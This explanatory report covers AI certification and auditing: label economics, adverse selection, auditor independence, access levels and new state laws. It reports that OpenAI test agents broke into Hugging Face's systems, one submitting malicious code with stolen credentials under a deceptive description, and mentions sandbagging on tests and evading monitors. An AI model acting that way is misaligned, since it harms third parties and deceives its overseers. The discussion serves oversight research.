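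An earlier assessment had found faults that could not be fixed because the original software was no longer in development. Autischer and colleagues therefore rebuilt the software, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The Fraunhofer catalogue covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They examined only reliability and fairness because they ran out of time for the other areas they had also rated as medium risk.

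| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in the chosen emotion | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model divides its confidence among the four emotions. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386, when each emotion gets 25%. The original model was therefore close to undecided about a typical face, even though its top choice was right more than half the time. Its documentation gave accuracy figures but did not show this, so the researchers noticed only when they ran the model. Internal control could miss a similar problem, because the provider can rely heavily on reading its own file.

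The researchers then enlarged the model from about 1,700 parameters to more than 300,000, added more photographs, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. They also added labels for gender, race and age, some of which another program had estimated. Much of this work was prompted by the catalogue's questions, which is the study's best evidence that an assessment can improve a product. The size of the improvement is less certain because the two versions were not tested on the same photographs.

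The higher confidence may also have a downside. If 78.7% is the average confidence for all the test photographs, the improved model is overconfident, since it was right only 68.2% of the time.

The fairness results show how much the catalogue left to the assessors:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
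| Aged 70 and over | 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues considered the gaps by gender and race acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness requirements. It passed on reliability because its overall accuracy exceeded a 60% minimum. If the same minimum had applied to each group, it would have failed for people aged 70 and over. The researchers could not find more photographs of older people, and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. They accepted that the problem would need to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. The judgement is defensible for an art installation, but another assessor could have failed the system on the same figures.

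The tests also could not establish whether the software recognises emotions. They measured how often its output matched the labels on photographs, and a person who looks calm may be frightened. A recital of the AI Act mentions "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of such systems.

The catalogue also could not be used to establish whether the system was legal. Autischer and colleagues stress that it is not a harmonised standard and does not replace the act's conformity assessment. Since February 2025, the act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer could not use the same software to monitor staff, however well it scored. Because emotion recognition counts as biometric, a provider cannot use internal control until the relevant standards exist, so under the current rules a commercial version would need assessment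 by a notified body.

### Dates and notified bodies

The Commission proposed changing the Act's timetable in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the change on 8 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). The regulation cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements among its reasons. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

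| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, including hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. In 2028, an employer could therefore still be using hiring software that has not been assessed under the AI Act.

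An official total of the notified bodies designated under the act is hard to find, even in late 2026. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up both a notifying authority, which designates these bodies, and a market surveillance authority. By June 2026, only nine of the 27 had both and six had neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A provider can use a notified body from any member state, so a few bodies could serve the whole EU if they had enough staff. But if the standards are still unfinished in December 2027 and notified bodies are scarce, companies with new biometric systems may have to wait to sell them. The hiring vendor would not have this problem, because it can assess its own software with or without a standard.

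## When a label tells buyers and users something

The main argument for voluntary certification is economic. A vendor that spends money making its hiring software fair wants to earn it back. Some employers would pay more for fair software, but they can't tell which vendors have worked to make theirs fair. In a July 2026 paper, Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the fullest current case that an independent label would solve this problem.

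The argument has three premises: buyers cannot see quality, a credible label separates good products from bad ones, and buyers reward products that have the label.

### How good products can disappear

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", an American term for bad used cars, describes what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose sound hiring software is worth €100,000 to an employer and costs €90,000 to supply, while unsound software is worth €40,000 and costs €30,000. If 70% of products are sound and employers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, €82,000. Vendors of sound software would lose at least €8,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. Employers can then buy only unsound software, even though they would pay enough for sound software if they could identify it.

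Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI is in a similar position because customers and investors cannot see the work of safety teams and ethics boards. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Akerlof's model would predict that careful vendors leave the market, but the survey is small and does not show this happening.

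Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that model cards can solve this, because vendors who write candidly expose themselves to lawsuits and competitors, and buyers have little reason to trust documents that no one has checked.

### Which existing schemes send a signal

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten existing instruments as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. They mention eight dimensions, but their table has seven. These three matter most for the economic argument:

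| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and due diligence guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
| US NIST risk management framework | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark | None | Partial | None |
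| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | None |

They conclude that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves, and that only the Swiss Digital Trust Label sends buyers a strong signal. They propose a new kind of certificate with several levels, the higher of which require evidence of benefit.

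The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on published documents, and some are debatable. The AI Act gets "strong" for assurance, although the hiring vendor would assess its own software. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" for market signal, although companies advertise their certificates. The Swiss label's "strong" rating is little evidence of its effect on sales. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, promotes certification and so has an interest in finding a gap that a new certificate could fill. The paper's general finding that few of these instruments were designed for buyers is still plausible.

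### When only sound vendors apply

A label can separate sound vendors from unsound ones if it costs the unsound ones more to earn. Suppose that a label brings any vendor an extra €100,000, and that a certifier could either test the software thoroughly or check only the paperwork:

| | Sound vendor | Unsound vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of passing a thorough test | €40,000 | €150,000 |
| Net gain | €60,000 | −€50,000 |
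| Cost of passing a paper check | €40,000 | €50,000 |
| Net gain | €60,000 | €50,000 |

An unsound vendor would have to collect better data and retrain its model to pass a thorough test, so applying is not worthwhile. If the certifier only checks documents, the vendor can hire a consultant to write the missing policies. Sound and unsound vendors then both apply, and an employer can no longer use the label to distinguish them.

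A label tells buyers and users something only if its value to a vendor lies between what it costs a sound vendor and what it costs an unsound one to obtain. Raising the fee is a poor substitute for a better test, because a certifier is unlikely to know vendors' finances well enough to set the right amount. Under the paper check, an extra fee of €55,000 would deter only the unsound vendor, but €45,000 would deter neither and €65,000 would deter both.

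The example also assumes that both vendors gain equally from the label. But a vendor that employers distrust may need it much more than a well-known vendor with satisfied customers, which may not need it.

### When the wrong vendors apply

Suppose 700 of 1,000 vendors are sound. Only 20% of sound vendors apply for a label, compared with 60% of unsound ones. The certifier passes 95% of sound applicants and 40% of unsound ones.

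| | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Applicants | 140 | 180 | 44% |
| Certified | 133 | 72 | 65% |
| Not certified | 567 | 228 | 71% |

The certifier's test works, raising the share of sound vendors from 44% among applicants to 65% among those certified. But because of what economists call adverse selection, an employer who chose a certified vendor at random would be less likely to get sound software than one who ignored the label.

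Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. A label should raise a buyer's confidence that a vendor is sound only if a larger share of sound vendors than of unsound ones have it. In the example, 19% of sound vendors and 24% of unsound ones are certified, so the label should lower the buyer's confidence.

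The certifier could fix this by passing fewer than about 32% of unsound applicants. Requiring every vendor to apply would also fix it. With the same test, the certifier would then pass 665 sound vendors and 120 unsound ones, so a certified product would have an 85% chance of being sound. A buyer judging a label therefore has to consider who applied as well as the quality of the audit.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

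Adverse selection did happen with TRUSTe, an American organisation whose seals websites displayed from the late 1990s to reassure visitors about privacy. Microsoft and eBay displayed them. In 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seal programmes as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) The comparison covered about half a million popular sites:

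| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 94.6% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 97.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. They may have failed SiteAdvisor's tests more often because they tended to be more complex and so had more ways to fail. But the difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or offered downloads, and also when Edelman adjusted for the sites' popularity.

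The seal had started with more trustworthy members. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman's comparison assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour before they were rated. The pattern fits the theory that a label first earns a good reputation from honest members, and less honest ones then join to profit from it before users notice.

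An important limitation of the study is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy policies. One TRUSTe member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts and had a policy that let it share users' email addresses. A test address given to the site received 485 emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. The seal could therefore have been accurate about what it certified and still have misled visitors who took it as a sign of a decent business.

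TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result. In the example above, the certifier rejects 36% of applicants, and the label is still evidence against those that carry it.

TRUSTe rarely acted against members it had certified. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

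In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews of its members more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit, though it had become a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop making false statements about its certification process. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

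The FTC's case against TRUSTe shows that a seal can stay on a website for years without the checks visitors assume are behind it. The case does not confirm Edelman's finding that members were less trustworthy than other sites, because it was about whether TRUSTe had carried out the reviews it promised.

### Labels that did better

Edelman also studied a stricter competitor, the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American network of business organisations. Applicants had to be members of a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Of the 287 popular sites with this seal, 284 (99%) were trustworthy. If they had been no better than sites without it, about seven would have been untrustworthy instead of three. This difference favours the seal, but it was not statistically significant.

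The stricter checks also limited how many sites received the privacy seal. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The bureau's less demanding reliability seal had about 50,000 members, which were somewhat less trustworthy than the sites with the privacy seal.

Food labels offer clearer evidence. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that makers of healthier food tend to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often do not. A voluntary label is therefore some evidence that a product is healthier. When labels became compulsory, shoppers could see which products were less healthy, and they changed what they bought. Manufacturers would also find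 it hard to dispute a measured amount of fat, whereas "fair" and "transparent" are more open to interpretation.

Erlei and colleagues also cite published ratings that changed which health insurance plans people chose, and report cards that changed how health care providers behaved. But some providers responded by choosing their patients, since avoiding very sick people is an easy way to improve results. A vendor of hiring software could similarly submit it for testing only on the jobs where it works best.

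A price premium is weaker evidence that a label reflects quality. Edelman cites a study of comparison shopping sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. This suggests that buyers reward labels, but they might also reward a seal unrelated to quality.

### One label in three markets

Even an honest label can mean different things in different markets. Erlei and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 330 people, who judged whether skin marks were cancerous, loan applications deserved approval and hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

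Some participants saw a score for each system's accuracy in earlier tests. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, because they had done well in tests and worked poorly on new cases. The value of a high score therefore depended on how many bad systems were in the market:

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score | Share of those that were good | Chance that a high-scoring system was right |
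|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 25% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With nine bad systems, participants would therefore do better to ignore even high-scoring systems.

The scores helped participants choose better systems. They mostly avoided systems with low scores, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The benefit was smaller when nine of the ten systems were bad. The scores did not change how often participants delegated decisions.

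Another 30 participants, who had one good system and nine bad ones to choose from, also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good one every time. They still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to it, and earned about 20% less than if they had always done so. More information does not guarantee that people will use a good product. The conditions also favoured labelling, because the researchers supplied the scores and no vendor could manipulate them.

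### Whether trust rises for the right systems

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, studied whether labels make people trust AI more. They surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. Participants rated both from 0 to 100, then learned about the Digital Trust Label and rated both again as if the systems had earned it.

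| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The effect was particularly large for hiring, where willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64 among the 66 people who chose that example. But every participant saw the unlabelled version first, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected a higher rating the second time. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which then owned the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, though the researchers state that it had no part in the work.

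The systems were hypothetical, so the study cannot show whether they deserved the extra trust. In separate interviews with 12 people, some worried that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". Only two thought that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four categories, covered what they had expected. An employer might therefore trust the label more because they mistakenly think it guarantees fairness.

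*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In the Swiss survey, 49% of participants wanted the government to award such a label, 37% preferred a non-governmental organisation and only 5% named a company. The Digital Trust Label has since passed to a company, SGS.

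*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a possible reason for such mixed results. Labels may work best for systems that seem moderately trustworthy, because people already trust the best systems and a label won't persuade them to trust the worst.

A graded label could convey more than a seal that is either present or absent. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 participants fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with labels like traffic lights. Higher grades increased participants' trust in the products, their intention to use them and how much they valued them. This suggests that people would trust better products more if the grades were accurate. But the grades in the study were also fictional, and they still influenced participants.

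Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling grade. This is a problem for the economic argument that every vendor except the worst will want to be assessed because buyers treat a missing label as a bad sign. If buyers instead assume that an unlabelled product is average, a vendor that expects a low grade can choose not to apply. With a pass-or-fail seal, buyers also cannot tell whether a product without the seal failed the assessment or was never assessed.

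*Certified But Imperfect*, OwnYourAI's summary of the research, describes an experiment that varied how well an AI system worked. In it, 644 people used the system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, participants with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). They could not yet know whether the system was reliable, so the certificate raised trust whether or not it worked well.

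Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered far more to their trust than the certificate did. An unreliable system disappointed them more if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust. The certificate also helped people with an unreliable system by making them more likely to follow its advice when the advice was correct.

An employer who wrongly trusted hiring software would discover the mistake much more slowly. Employers see how the people they hire perform, but they rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. If a certificate makes employers less vigilant at the start, they may never get evidence that their trust was mistaken.

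### When buyers require the label

Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that certification may change little if buyers care more about price, speed or a familiar brand. They propose building certificates into decisions that companies already have to make, such as procurement, investment and insurance.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues use SOC 2, a standard for independent audits of how securely a service company handles its customers' data, as their main precedent. No law required these audits, but large companies began to demand independent evidence of security from their suppliers, and many made a SOC 2 report a condition of doing business. This shows that buyers can make a voluntary audit hard to avoid. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not provide evidence that SOC 2 reduced data breaches, so the precedent is better evidence about how audits become widespread than about whether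 they improve security.

The same could happen with hiring software if large employers and public bodies refused to buy it without a certificate. This would reduce adverse selection, because sound vendors that had not bothered to apply would now have to. In the earlier example, this alone would raise the share of certified vendors that are sound from 65% to 85%.

A purchasing requirement also makes the label more valuable to vendors of unsound software. If contracts worth €400,000 in profit depend on it, a vendor will spend €150,000 to pass a thorough test. If that money pays for better data and a retrained model, applicants benefit because the software they face is then sound. But if a €50,000 set of documents is enough to pass, the employer's requirement will mainly create work for consultants, and the software will be certified while still unsound.

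## Who does the assessing, who pays and what they may see

Requiring a certificate does little good if the certifier can't find faults, or would rather not. A credible assessor needs independence, competence and access, and an assessment can fail for lack of any one of them. In each of these invented cases, the assessor of the hiring software has the other two:

| Missing | The assessor | The result |
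|---|---|---|
| Independence | A specialist firm that sees everything but earns half its income from the vendor | It finds that the software rejects suitable older applicants, and leaves this out of its report |
| Competence | A firm with no ties to the vendor and full access, but no experience of testing AI | It pools all jobs into one ratio and misses a large gap in full-time jobs |
| Access | Independent specialists who can only send test applications through a website | They cannot tell whether employers get the same version |

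Independence is often in doubt even when the certifier is a third party, because the vendor usually chooses the certifier and pays the bill.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

TRUSTe's skipped reviews suggest that certifiers can be lenient with the companies they certify, but don't show how much payment contributes to that leniency. The best evidence on the effect of payment comes from factories in India.

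Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid less for a typical audit than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

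Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they chose at random which plants would switch to the new system:

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
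|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | 45,000 rupees ($900); in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings |

For a back-check, staff from an engineering college arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

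Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

The reform removed most of the false reporting. These approximate figures, calculated from the researchers' estimates, cover all the pollutants:

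| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and those firms reported far more violations at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed system.

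About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction was mainly in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

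The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many were still over the limit afterwards. Their owners had the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

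The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began in the second year.

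The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### From chimneys to software

The conflict of interest is the same in AI. A vendor that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. Professional rules may not be enough to prevent this, since Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification.

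Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Pollutants have an agreed measure, so two engineers who sample the same chimney by the same method should get similar numbers. Fairness measures can conflict, so two honest testers of the same hiring software can get opposite results. A bonus for agreeing with the back-checker could then reward auditors for guessing which measure the back-checker will use.

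If a certification scheme fixed the test in advance, a second laboratory could rerun it on the same version of the software, and any large difference between their results would need explaining. This would work for shortlisting rates or file-reading errors, but not for a judgement such as whether a company takes complaints seriously. The vendor would also have to keep the tested version, because an AI product can change in ten days.

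Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. AI developers also often know when they are being tested, because evaluators need special accounts. This matters most when the test is whether a company would notice somebody misusing its product.

An honest audit also needs a reader with the power to act on it. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. If nobody would penalise a vendor of hiring software for a bad report, a more truthful auditor might produce a different report without the vendor changing the software.

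### What each level of access can support

Even an auditor with the right incentives can only report on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators of the most advanced models usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers can influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

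The paper, from January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. It concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The costs are the researchers' own very uncertain estimates:

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
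| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | The company's own test results are repeatable, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
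| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; any record or employee | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

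An auditor who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can examine how the model produces an answer as well as the answer itself. This can help reveal whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

Queries can be enough to check a narrow claim. To find out whether the hiring software shortlists women and men at similar rates on 10,000 test applications, an auditor needs only the applications and the results. Checking whether employers receive the version that passed requires a way to compare the tested and delivered versions. If the vendor claims that a manager reviews every failed test before release, the auditor needs records and interviews with staff, because queries can't verify that claim.

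Access to a version without safeguards helps assessors tell whether a chatbot that refuses to write malicious code is unable to write it or is being blocked by a filter. Ordinary users see the same refusal in both cases, but getting round the filter is dangerous only if the chatbot can write the code.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor can be right about one system and still give a misleading impression of the company. The auditor might examine the best-known product while staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. The company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights where a thief could copy them. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

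Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since weights and training methods are valuable and some test results could help criminals. Other industries have found ways to give access despite similar concerns. For example, a company considering buying another may send a "clean team" that can read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

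Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 unachievable at the time but thought both might become feasible during 2027 if companies and governments invested in them quickly. Level 1 is already expensive for a small vendor. An auditor at that level takes the company's statements largely on trust, but a reader who sees only the word "audited" could easily assume that the auditor verified much more.

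Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from greater demand for audits. The proposed levels are still useful to a sceptical buyer because they show what an auditor at each level could miss.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how hard it is to combine access with independence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits.

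METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment. METR did accept free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire level 1 audit, though the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price to provide.

The investigators needed the credits because they had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Three people could not read them in six days, so they had AI agents do much of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken their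 investigation.

METR reports that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

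OpenAI also controlled much of the access:

| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Period under investigation | OpenAI set the dates |
| Subject | The agents' behaviour, but not its origins in training, the safeguards or OpenAI's plans to fix the problem |
| Main model involved | METR could not run it; OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either |
| Records | OpenAI supplied them, and attested that the agents' records were unredacted |
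| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

METR's account of OpenAI is mostly favourable. Nine OpenAI researchers answered its questions in some depth. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more data. METR was free to describe the terms of the inquiry. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Tests on a sample of the agents' messages suggested that METR had received over 90% of the relevant activity.

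OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so the shared publication date does not mean METR endorsed it.

An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a company for its next opportunity to investigate, and for METR this dependence may have mattered more than the credits. METR could not keep the credits as income, and it published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. But it acknowledges in a footnote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and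 redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested making similar investigations of AI compulsory after serious incidents. METR itself wants more access for outside experts, so that they can run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

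A legal right of access would reduce the need to stay on good terms with the company. Independent funding for computing would also help, but it would not have been enough in this case, because the investigators could have used another company's model only if OpenAI had let them process the confidential records with it.

### New state laws

Two weeks after METR's report, California's governor signed SB 813, a law on "independent verification organizations". These are AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising them and the procedures for suspending or removing them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It sets no deadline for recognising the first one, although Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, describes the 2028 date as a deadline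 for certifying the organisations.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and the first of its kind in the United States. No developer has to hire a recognised auditor or undergo an audit, and recognising an auditor does not mean that the state endorses any product the auditor has examined.

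SB 813 deals unevenly with the three conditions of a credible assessment:

- **Competence:** The agency must consider whether an auditor has staff with enough technical expertise, and applicants must submit the tests and methods they plan to use.
- **Independence:** The company under assessment may not control the auditor's conclusions. It may pay the auditor "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result.
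- **Access:** The law gives auditors no right to see anything. They have to negotiate access with the company.

The payment rule prevents the crudest abuse, but the company can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency and hire a different one next year. The law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. The agency can remove an auditor for material misrepresentations in its reports, but a similar power held by Gujarat's regulator did little to stop false readings when nobody was checking them.

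Recognised auditors must also report each year to the agency and the legislature. The report covers their methods and any changes to their governance, funding or application details. It does not have to include audit results or how many companies failed, so a buyer could read it without learning whether the auditor ever finds anything wrong.

Another Californian law, AB 1405, provides for a registry of AI auditors by 2029. A registry can help buyers find out who does this work, but a listing is evidence of competence only if someone has checked the auditors listed.

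Illinois has provided for annual audits. These suit things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for safety decisions, but are less suited to a model's behaviour, because a developer may change the model or its filters many times between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding reviews after major releases and incidents, and automatic monitoring for the parts that change fastest.

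Europe's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess their models, if they can find qualified ones. That condition could matter, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI.

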